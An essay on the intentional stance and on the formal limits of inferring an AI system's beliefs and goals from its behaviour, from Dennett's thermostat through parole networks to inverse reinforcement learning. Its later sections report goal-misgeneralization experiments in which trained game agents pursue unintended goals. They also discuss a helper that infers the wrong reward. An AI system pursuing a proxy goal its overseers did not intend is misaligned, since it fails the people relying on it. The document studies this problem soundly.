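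McCarthy's short reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), answers the last complaint well. He said that describing a system as having beliefs is useful only when that is the best way to express what people know about it, which is only sometimes true of thermostats. For example, one might tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. He compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would need a number system just to count empty collections and single objects, but the system is better for including 0 and 1. McCarthy and Searle largely failed to address each other's positions on whether the thermostat literally has beliefs. Searle admitted that he was asserting his view without argument, and McCarthy showed that the description is useful, which Searle had not denied.

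Bennett's requirement that beliefs and desires unify otherwise unrelated episodes gives a better reason to doubt that a thermostat has beliefs. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that an animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers exactly those episodes. But in any one thermostat, a single mechanism covers exactly the episodes in which it "believes" that the room is cold. The belief unifies episodes only across different makes of thermostat, which was the advantage McCarthy mentioned.

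### Giving the thermostat more to do

Dennett thought we shouldn't attribute even a few beliefs about rooms and boilers to a thermostat, because the same control box, connected to a different sensor and switch, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Strictly, we can say only that it believes that some A is too F or too G, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F. One of its states is about a particular boiler only because someone connected the box to that boiler.

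He then imagined improving the device with an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition gives the device's inner states a larger role, since it can reach the same conclusion by several routes and use it for several purposes. Each addition also reduces the number of other jobs the device could do. Nobody could unplug the improved device and use it to drive a train, and if someone moved it to new surroundings, it would register the change and adjust.

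As more is added to the thermostat, fewer interpretations of its states make sense. Eventually only one remains in practice, though others always remain possible in principle, and people then say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. Dennett held that there is "no magic moment" at which real belief begins. A thermostat and a person differ in degree, but the difference is so large that understanding how a thermostat works inside helps very little in understanding a person.

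On Dennett's account, the thermostat's beliefs look fake because they are about hardly anything in particular, not because human beliefs are a different kind of thing. Searle would not have accepted this explanation, because he held that giving cameras and motors to a program that understands nothing does not make it understand. But Dennett's scale is still useful to someone who leaves that dispute open, because it draws attention to how many independent ways a system has to find out about a thing and act on it, which engineers can check.

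### Observers who could do without beliefs

Dennett's answer to the lectern requires the intentional stance to give predictions that the observer would otherwise lack. Whether something has beliefs then seems to depend on the observer. A heating engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Nozick's Martians, who calculate Wall Street particle by particle, can predict a stockbroker without mentioning them either. Dennett considered it intolerable that someone should be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one.

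Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, and he illustrated this with a contest. A Martian and an Earthling watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. From what she says, the caller is on the way home, is bringing the boss to dinner and should pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but has to calculate every event of the journey, including the braking at a junction that prevents a collision. The Earthling's success would look like magic to the Martian, who lacks the idea that people have plans.

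Dennett noticed that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and desires. He took this to show that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves and one another. That is plausible, but it doesn't support attributing beliefs to the thermostat, since nobody needs to bet against it or learn from it.

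People who know all the relevant physics sometimes still take the intentional stance. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed chains, and the chains formed "snakes". When a plastic bead attached to one end of a snake, the snake began to swim, picking up loose spheres and going faster as it grew. One of the physicists joked about its bad temper, although the laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid flow explain its behaviour completely.

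The case shows that people can understand how something works and still see it as a hungry predator, but not that this description is a good one. The snake swims erratically, so calling it hungry does little to help predict where it will go next. Beim Graben himself treats predictability from the intentional stance as necessary but not sufficient for real belief.

### Patterns and compression

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett tried to define when a pattern exists, whether or not anyone needs it. He printed six frames of 900 dots each. Every frame began as five black bars, with runs of ten black dots alternating with runs of ten white ones in each row, and a program then added random noise, from 1% in one frame to 50% in another. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, but it may take fewer to state the rule and list the exceptions. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description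 of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody ever finds that description.

Information theory gives the size of the saving. If noise changes a fraction q of the dots at random, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about

900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits

With 1% noise the exceptions take about 73 bits and the rule might take another 50, so the message is far shorter than 900 bits. With 25% noise the exceptions take about 730 bits, so the saving is small. With 50% noise they take all 900, so stating the rule only makes the message longer, and no trace of the bars remains.

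One could send an even shorter message by calling the frames A to F and sending a single letter, but only if the receiver already had all six frames. A general system would need a name for every possible arrangement of 900 dots, and those names would be 900 bits long, so giving each arrangement its own name saves nothing.

This answers the objection about the Martians, because a short description exists even for someone who doesn't need one. Dennett's best illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell will be off. Anyone can be a super-physicist in this world, since nothing is hidden and the rule never fails. Yet one could in principle build a computer out of these cells and program it to play chess. Someone using only the rule would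 have to track a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to predict the computer's next move, while someone who recognised it as a chess player could look for the best move.

A shorter description may also be less accurate. Dennett imagined two people who bet on the next dot in a series, one using a simple pattern that often fails and the other a complicated pattern that fails less often. As long as each allows for their pattern's errors when choosing odds, both can get rich, and neither has to admit that the other's pattern is the only real one. Dennett thought explaining people by their beliefs is like betting on the simple pattern.

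The thermostat follows a real pattern by this test, because "it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is colder" is much shorter than an account of its atoms. But "it turns the heat on below 19 degrees" is also much shorter, and it leaves nothing out. Nobody has a description of the chess machine that omits beliefs and goals and is nearly as short as one that includes them. A fairer test of whether a system's beliefs are worth mentioning would compare the belief-desire description with the best available alternative instead of with a list of particles. Dennett's criterion for a real pattern doesn't require this comparison, which is partly why so many systems meet it.

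### A machine that looks up its answers

Compression measures what an observer gains from describing behaviour in terms of beliefs. It doesn't measure what produces the behaviour, which the philosopher Ned Block argued matters too. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one side's remarks all make sense. To keep those remarks convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence A, a machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and prints its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

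The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the man's games is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

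Block was writing about intelligence, but his machine is just as much a problem for interpretationism. The best way to predict its answers is to ask what Aunt Bertha believes and wants, which works as well for the machine as for her. If successful prediction is enough for belief, then the machine has all of Aunt Bertha's beliefs, even though it only looks up its answers in a very long list.

One reply is that such a machine could never exist. Block himself supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and that a conceivable machine is a counterexample to such a claim even if it could never exist. Adding to the definition that the system must avoid this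 explosion in size doesn't help either, because, as Block pointed out, anyone who adds that has agreed with him that the internal process matters.

Block seems right about definitions, but the range of situations to be covered still matters when we assess a real machine. Dennett observed that even a 10% increase in what a system must handle tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. He inferred that the brain, which is finite but copes with an almost unlimited range of situations, must represent them in some efficient, general way. Similarly, a real machine that can talk sensibly about almost everything can't be using a complete list of responses, so its success is good evidence of some more general organisation, though not necessarily one like a person's.

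This reply works only when there are too many possible cases to list. A simple classifier has few enough that Block's machine would be easy to build. Suppose a parole tool takes an age from 18 to 77, a number of earlier convictions from 0 to 19, and one of ten grades of offence. It has 60 × 20 × 10 = 12,000 possible inputs, so a spreadsheet with that many rows could reproduce its scores exactly.

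### A parole network with one desire

Real parole tools may take more facts than this. Zerilli applies the intentional stance to a neural network from a 2017 dissertation by Turgut Ozkan, which takes 80 facts relevant to reoffending and classifies people as posing a risk or not. Between input and output are three hidden layers, of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and there is a single output, the network has

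80 × 10 + 10 × 40 + 40 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 1,364

connection weights. That is tiny by current standards, but still far too many for anyone to work out the network's policy by reading them.

On Zerilli's account, the network's beliefs are of two sorts. Some are the facts that someone feeds in, such as the person's age and current offence, which correspond to a chess program's beliefs about where the pieces stand. The others are generalisations that the network acquired in training and that its weights encode only implicitly. He calls this use of "belief" analogical, because these states do for someone predicting the network what beliefs do for someone predicting a person. He gives some deliberately crude examples of what the generalisations might be:

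- If the seriousness of the offence is above m and the person is older than b, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the number of recorded episodes is above n, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the person behaved well, the risk is low; otherwise it is high.

Suppose that seriousness runs from 1 to 10, with m = 8 and b = 21. Zerilli's example is a well-behaved 18-year-old who has committed a first offence, in category 7. The first rule gives low risk because 7 is not above 8 (and 18 is not above 21). The second also gives low risk, provided n is at least 1, because there has been only one episode. The third gives low risk because the offender is well behaved. An observer who knows only these rules can predict the classification.

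The rules conflict for a well-behaved 30-year-old whose first offence is in category 9. The first gives high risk and the other two give low risk, and nothing in the list settles which should prevail. Zerilli warns that generalisations of this kind may hold only for particular decisions and contradict others that hold more widely. Here the observer also needs to know how much each belief counts against the others, which depends on the weights. The rationality assumption doesn't supply that information. A rational forecaster would rely most on whatever best predicted the outcome in past cases, but the observer would need the training records to work out what that was.

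On this account, the network's only desire is to assign a risk score, which Zerilli concedes is rather trivial. A thermostat works to restore the temperature if someone opens a window, and a chess program keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does. But the parole network just reproduces the kind of response it learned, so saying that it wants to do this is close to saying that it wants to do what it does. Zerilli replies that the goal is still useful for prediction. No one can predict a parole officer's decision from the officer's beliefs about reoffending without also knowing the officer's aim, because a corrupt officer might want to release a particular prisoner for private reasons. With the network, one can safely assume that there is no ulterior motive.

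People attribute an honest aim to an officer because the officer might have had a different one, and they would change their minds if the decisions looked suspicious. But nothing the network did would change anyone's mind about whether it wants to assign scores, which makes that desire a little like the lectern's. The desire is also too weak for anyone to predict anything from it, since random scores would satisfy it. The desire has to be for accurate scores, but then it is unclear what they should be accurate about. If the training labels record arrests, "it wants to predict crime" and "it wants to predict arrests" lead us to expect exactly the same scores.

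The network's beliefs, like the thermostat's, are only loosely tied to a particular subject. It gets a person's age from one column of numbers and cannot check it any other way. If a clerk swapped two columns, the network would not detect the error, and the same design could process loan figures just as well. It has many more rules than McCarthy's thermostat, but its links to the world are hardly any richer. A system can therefore be very hard to understand and still be near the bottom of Dennett's scale. A language model agent that can read a file, run a test and compare the two has more of what Dennett added to his thermostat.

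### Two tools with identical outputs

Suppose a parole board has two tools that always give the same score, a list of three rules and a deep network. A clerk can predict the first by reading the rules, but at first nobody can predict the network except by treating it as believing that certain kinds of people are dangerous. If the stance applies only where it gives predictions that are otherwise unavailable, as Dennett's answer to the lectern example suggests, the network has beliefs and the rule list does not. But if the clerk then discovers that the two tools always agree, the clerk can predict the network by reading the rules. The network would then seem to have lost its beliefs, although nothing about it has changed.

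An interpretationist should answer that the two tools have the same beliefs, because they behave the same way and how well the stance would work is an objective fact about their behaviour. Zerilli accepts that simple systems count as rational on Dennett's theory, but adds that people can often explain them well without talking about agents. McCarthy thought that attributing mental qualities to a machine is most straightforward when its structure is known, but most useful when its structure is largely unknown. On this view, the network's opacity is a reason to talk about its beliefs, but the network has no beliefs that the rule list lacks.

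Dennett also denied that there must be some further fact behind the behaviour. In a footnote to *Real Patterns*, he described two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but think it is running different programs, and so disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He held that the question of which program it is really running has no answer.

Someone persuaded by Block can reply that even if the two tools give identical outputs, one might produce them in a way that involves beliefs and the other might not. This is a serious reply, but it doesn't favour the network. In the rule list, anyone can point to the condition about the seriousness of the offence and change the tool's behaviour by editing one number. The network may contain nothing so definite. For all the clerk knows, it has memorised a great many separate cases and is closer to Block's machine than the rule list is.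 If internal structure determines whether a tool has beliefs, someone has to look inside, and the rule list may turn out to have the better claim to having them.

It is also possible that neither tool has beliefs worth mentioning, and for tools this simple that seems the most sensible view. The three rules cover exactly the same cases as the supposed beliefs without using any mental vocabulary, so by Bennett's standard the beliefs unify nothing. One can still say that both tools have beliefs in the sense that a thermostat does, but the parole board would learn nothing from this that it couldn't learn from the rules.

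All of this assumes that the tools would agree on every possible input. In practice, people are likely to know only that the tools have agreed on every applicant so far, which is much weaker. Suppose that every past applicant over 21 had at least two earlier arrests, and that every younger one had fewer. The rule list uses age, but the network may have learned to use arrests, and their scores would still have matched. Now suppose a 40-year-old applies who has committed a category 9 offence but has never been arrested before. The rule list rates this applicant high risk, while the network rates them low. Anyone who had explained the network's earlier scores by its beliefs about age would have predicted every score correctly, but their explanation would have been wrong each time.

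## What mathematical results say about reading beliefs and goals from behaviour

Whoever explained the parole network by its beliefs about age had seen too few kinds of applicant. Mathematical work suggests that there are limits to how far watching a system in more situations can narrow down its beliefs and goals. An observer can calculate whether attributing a goal to a system helps to predict its behaviour, but could not work out the goal from behaviour alone, even knowing what the system would do in every possible situation.

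### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They set the design stance aside and compared two families of description. A device description is a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes the best available action towards it, with some rate of error. Each family assigns a probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen, averaged over all the descriptions in the family. Call these averages M_d for devices and M_g for agents. If the observer starts out thinking that the two families are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

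P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The averaging stops a family from being preferred just because it is large. A family that could have fitted almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many behaviours, so it gives little to the one that occurred.

The test used a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent family included four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device family used rules that depended only on the object's last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. In the table, "surprise" is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a family assigned to the object's path, so lower is better.

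| Path of the object | Surprise for devices | Surprise for agents | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 100% |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

For the object that went straight to a balloon, the gap in surprise is about 6.85, so the path is roughly 940 (e^6.85) times as probable under the agent family. The inefficient route still counts as an agent's because an object would be very unlikely to reach that balloon by accident.

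The results depend heavily on what the observer puts into each family. One object headed for a balloon and then turned towards another. Treated as an agent with a single fixed goal, it had a surprise of 92.1, worse than the device family's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the figure fell to 30.3. Similarly, someone might say that the wall-following object "wants to avoid walls", but the agent family did not include that goal.

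Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule it follows and the goal it serves are about equally simple to state. To apply their formulas, suppose a thermostat gets five cold readings and five warm ones, and turns the heat on every time it is cold and off every time it is warm. The device family treats cold and warm readings separately and allows any frequency of turning the heat on for each. Averaged over all frequencies, the probability of five "on" responses to the cold readings is 1/6, as is the probability of five "off" responses to the warm ones. The device family therefore gives the whole behaviour a probability of M_d = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36.

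Let the agent family have two goals, to keep the room at the set temperature or to keep it as far away as possible. An agent with the first goal and an error rate ε does the right thing ten times running with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of ε from 0 to 1. An agent with the opposite goal would have made ten mistakes out of ten. That has probability ε¹⁰, which also averages 1/11. Therefore M_g = 1/11, and

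P(agent) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) ≈ 0.77

If the observer had started with eighteen more goals, each calling for the same action at every temperature, the result would drop to about 0.25, even though nothing about the thermostat had changed. The added goals take up most of the agent family's probability but fit the record badly. Orseau and colleagues accept this sort of dependence on the observer's starting assumptions and call the probability subjective.

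The calculation also gives no reason to prefer one of the two opposite goals, because it allows error rates of up to 100%. If the observer allows only error rates below one half, wanting the set temperature becomes about 2,000 times as likely as wanting the opposite. But that restriction is a weak rationality assumption. The observer brought it to the evidence and didn't find it there. (The symmetry is weaker in the grid, where an object with four moves has several different ways to be wrong.)

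### Any goal and any beliefs

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) removes the arbitrary restriction to a short list of goals and lets the observer attribute any goal together with any beliefs about the world. An imaginary environment represents both the goal and the beliefs. It responds to the system's actions in a specified way and sometimes produces a success signal, which the system may be unable to detect. The observer may attribute this environment to the system if the system's policy maximises the chance of at least one success in it. The environment represents what the system believes, so it need not resemble the real one.

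Every system has at least one such interpretation, because every policy is optimal in an environment where nothing the system does affects its chance of success. McGregor and colleagues also proved that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. For any deterministic policy, they imagine an environment in which any departure from that policy makes success impossible. A policy that chooses at random can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

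A deterministic thermostat therefore qualifies as a perfectly rational agent, and so does a lectern, if standing still counts as its output. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. The result is less damaging to Orseau and colleagues than it sounds, because they ask whether a goal gives a short description that predicts the behaviour, and specifying the contrived environment means writing out the whole policy. Dennett's procedure would also reject that environment, because he attributes the beliefs that a system ought to have given its actual surroundings. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank some attributions above others, which is what Dennett needed the notion of an intentional system to do.

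Their work also shows how closely beliefs and desires are tied. Suppose a system wants to succeed at least once and cannot tell whether it already has. After the first step, there is a 90% chance that it has succeeded and is in a place where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has not yet succeeded and is in a place where only action B would bring success. The best policy is always to do B, since a second success is worth nothing. An observer who ignored the first step would conclude that the system was sure it had not yet succeeded. McGregor and colleagues proved that one can always attribute beliefs that are updated by Bayes' rule and also by assuming, at every step, that success has not yet come.

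### How much a goal improves prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. The observer proposes a utility function, which plays the same role as a reward function. For each level of competence, the observer finds the most random policy that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and the competence. The score is the accuracy of the best of these policies in predicting the system's actions, minus the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability given to the action taken.

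In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8, and the score for wanting cheese is

[0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2] − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

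On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always switches correctly also scores 0.69 per decision for wanting the set temperature. It does much better here than on Orseau and colleagues' measure because MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal with random guessing, not with the best rule that leaves goals out. The thermostat therefore gets the maximum score even though the rule "on when cold" predicts its behaviour equally well. The measure sensibly gives a system 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so a thermostat disconnected from the boiler would score 0 for room temperature even if it kept switching on and off as before.

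The score also falls when a goal is easy to achieve by accident. In a grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area from one square to four, and an optimal player's score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. But when they used an algorithm to find the utility function that best predicted the player's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The player always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal than the official one predicted its behaviour better.

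A system's score for pursuing a goal depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the actions it produces, so MacDermott and colleagues think scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. Conversely, a system may score low because the observer did not consider the outcome it was pursuing.

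A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and say one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. That would be sensible for most purposes, but it assumes beforehand that a system which reliably fails to get something doesn't want it.

### A heater that might want the opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much rests on decisions of this kind. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what people do and tries to infer the reward function behind it. People are often irrational, so the program has to infer two things at once. One is the reward function R. The other is what they call the planner p, which is whatever turns a reward function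 into a policy, including any biases and blunders along the way. An account of a policy π is a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

p(R) = π

Suppose a heater controller turns the heat on at 20 degrees and off at 24, and that heating raises the temperature by one degree while not heating lowers it by one. The goal of having the room at 22 degrees can be represented by a reward equal to minus the distance between the resulting temperature and 22, and the opposite goal by a reward equal to that distance.

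| Starting temperature and action | Next temperature | Reward if it wants 22 degrees | Reward if it wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, heat on | 21 | −1 | 1 |
| 20, heat off | 19 | −3 | 3 |
| 24, heat on | 25 | −3 | 3 |
| 24, heat off | 23 | −1 | 1 |

A rational planner takes the action with the highest reward. A heater that plans rationally and wants a temperature of 22 degrees turns the heat on at 20 and off at 24. A perfectly anti-rational planner takes the action with the lowest reward, so a heater that plans this way and wants to avoid 22 degrees does the same. The heater's behaviour therefore doesn't show which of the two it is.

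There are other options too. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. We could therefore assign the heater any goal, even one unrelated to temperature, and still account for its turning the heat on at 20 degrees.

These results assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more observation would not help. All the accounts of the heater predict the same behaviour, so someone who only wants to know when the heat will come on can use any of them. The choice matters to someone who wants to act on the heater's goal, or on a person's. From how a householder sets the heating, a machine built to help him could infer either that he wants the room comfortable or that he wants it unbearable, and would then make it so. More generally,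 whatever such a machine does, some reward function that fits everything it has observed makes its choice at least half as bad as the worst it could have made.

### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

A natural objection is that the anti-rational heater is implausible, and that scientists rule out such hypotheses by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An account consists of a planner and a reward function, and a program that describes both needs very little extra code to produce the policy. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.

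Three odd accounts come very close to that minimum:

- The system wants nothing, and its planner always outputs the policy.
- The system wants only to do what the policy prescribes at each moment, and it is rational.
- The system wants only to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and it is anti-rational.

Some accounts of a person's behaviour just take the policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, and add a line or two of code. The sensible account of the person's desires can't be much shorter than these. Putting one minus sign in front of its reward function and another in its planner also gives an account of almost the same length that fits the same behaviour. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate a person's desires from their exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann found that counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the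 sensible account. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the favoured account is a single symbol.

They also conjecture that for human beings the sensible account is much longer than the odd ones, because it must describe every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, also disagree about what is rational, so somebody has to choose between their judgments. The conjecture is plausible for people but weak for the heater. "It is rational and wants 22 degrees" is about as short as the rule the heater follows, so simplicity does not favour either description.

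An interpretationist can also question how far the odd accounts differ from the ordinary one. The shortest program for a strong chess policy may well be one that searches for winning moves. If so, someone who says that the machine wants nothing and merely follows this policy is still describing a search for winning moves, and an interpretationist would say that wanting to win amounts to no more than that. This reply deals fairly well with that account. It doesn't explain why people should describe the machine as wanting to win instead of as wanting to lose and always failing, unless, as Dennett thought, treating it as rational is part of what attributing a desire means.

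### Assumptions that would settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare this to Hume's point that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often assume noisy rationality, meaning that people make mistakes but take better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption rules out the anti-rational heater, but it fails when errors are systematic, because someone who makes the same mistake every time will appear to want its result.

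Dennett's rationality assumption is also a normative assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational accounts and those on which the planner ignores the reward. But it doesn't rule out the account on which the heater is rational and wants to turn on at 20 degrees and off at 24 for its own sake. To exclude that account, Dennett needs his other rule, that the observer should attribute the desires a system ought to have given its purpose. A heater's purpose is to keep rooms warm, so that is the desire the observer should attribute to it. Discussions of Dennett focus mostly on rationality, but the assumption about desires is just as important.

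The theorem supports Davidson's view that an interpreter must bring some assumption to the evidence, but assumptions other than rationality would also do. Someone who already knew exactly how Stich's lemonade seller gets his sums wrong could hold that faulty planner fixed and look for desires that, combined with it, would produce his behaviour. The theorem would be no more of an obstacle to them than to someone who assumes he is rational. The theorem also allows any function to count as a planner, and its conclusion would be much weaker without that.

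People largely agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Those assumptions may not hold for a machine with a very different history.

Another possibility is to look at how the system reaches its decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and the hand ends. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will probably win. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is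 below one half, she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him.

This requires knowing that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of her chance of winning. In a hand-written program, variable names are a good guide. Anyone looking inside a neural network must first interpret what they find, which also requires assumptions.

### Game players with ambiguous goals

A milder ambiguity remains even when everyone agrees that a system is competent, and more observation does help to resolve it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to get there reliably, and any observer would have said it wanted the coin. When the researchers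 put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

How often the player gets the coin is a poor measure of whether the coin is its goal, because the coin is often in its path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the player still picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, against a comparison figure of 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

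Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in other games. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined which choice was correct, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

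In a third game, the player was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training and plentiful in the test. The player made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

Langosco and colleagues also applied the formula from *Agents and Devices* to paths in a small grid. When a path went competently to the wrong place, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it, the same as for a path to the right place. For a path that got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The formula can therefore distinguish a player with an unintended goal from one that has lost its competence, but only because the observer can list every square that might be the goal.

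Changing the training removed most of the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the player's performance when the coin moved. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that a player trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. These experiments change what the player learns, and they also give observers evidence that separates "it wants the coin" from "it wants to go right". But this evidence helps only if observers assume that the player is trying to get what it reaches, because an anti-rational player that hated coins would behave the same way in every level as a rational player that wanted them.

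Looking inside the CoinRun player did not immediately reveal its goal either. The player has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who inferred the player's goal from these values would have expected it to stop at the wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the player ran straight through it in all 114 cases.

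### Predicting a competent system in new conditions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can predict in a very favourable case, where nearly everything Dennett assumed is true. The system always takes the action it expects to work best, the observer knows the system's goal, and the system's beliefs about the effects of its actions in the training environment are exactly right.

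In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. In training, A helps 40% of all patients and B helps 60%, so the system chooses B. The hospital now wants to use the system for patients taking another drug, which gives everyone who takes it this reading. The training data show that B helps all of the patients who would have had the reading anyway, and A helps half of them. But nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment when they have the reading.

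If the system believes that A would help none of this group and B would help two thirds of them, it expects A to help 20% of patients overall and B to help 80%, so it chooses B. If it believes that A would help the whole group and B would help none of them, it expects A to help 80% overall and B to help 40%, so it chooses A. Both sets of beliefs fit the training data perfectly, so the observer can conclude only that the system puts B's advantage somewhere between −40 and +80 percentage points.

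Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which an observer can rule out at least one decision. This condition is easier to meet if the new situation was already common in training. If the system's only information is that something about the environment has changed, no record of its behaviour rules out any decision.

Adding assumptions, such as competence in several environments or some knowledge of what causes what, narrows the range, and weakening the assumptions widens it. If the system's beliefs about the training environment may be slightly wrong, B's possible disadvantage in the example grows from 40 points to 55. The CoinRun player was pursuing something other than the outcome that the observer measured. If a system may be doing the same, and the observer knows nothing about how its goal is related to that outcome, its behaviour in training places no limit on what it will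 do elsewhere.

They also considered fairness, which matters for systems like the parole tool. On their definition, a system intends to be fair if its own model of the world implies that each person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They proved that any record of behaviour is compatible with both having and lacking this intention. Auditors can measure whether one group does worse than another, but they can't infer from this whether the system intended to be fair. Beliefs about harm are a little easier to infer, because behaviour puts some limits on how much harm the system could expect its decisions to do.

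How much an observer can learn also depends on the task. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports a navigation experiment in which agents' motivations could be inferred from their movements with nearly perfect accuracy, but their belief systems with less than 50% accuracy. An agent in that task could behave neutrally indefinitely, so its beliefs often had no visible effect on its behaviour. As remedies, the paper suggests questioning the agents or placing them among others with whom they must compete or negotiate.

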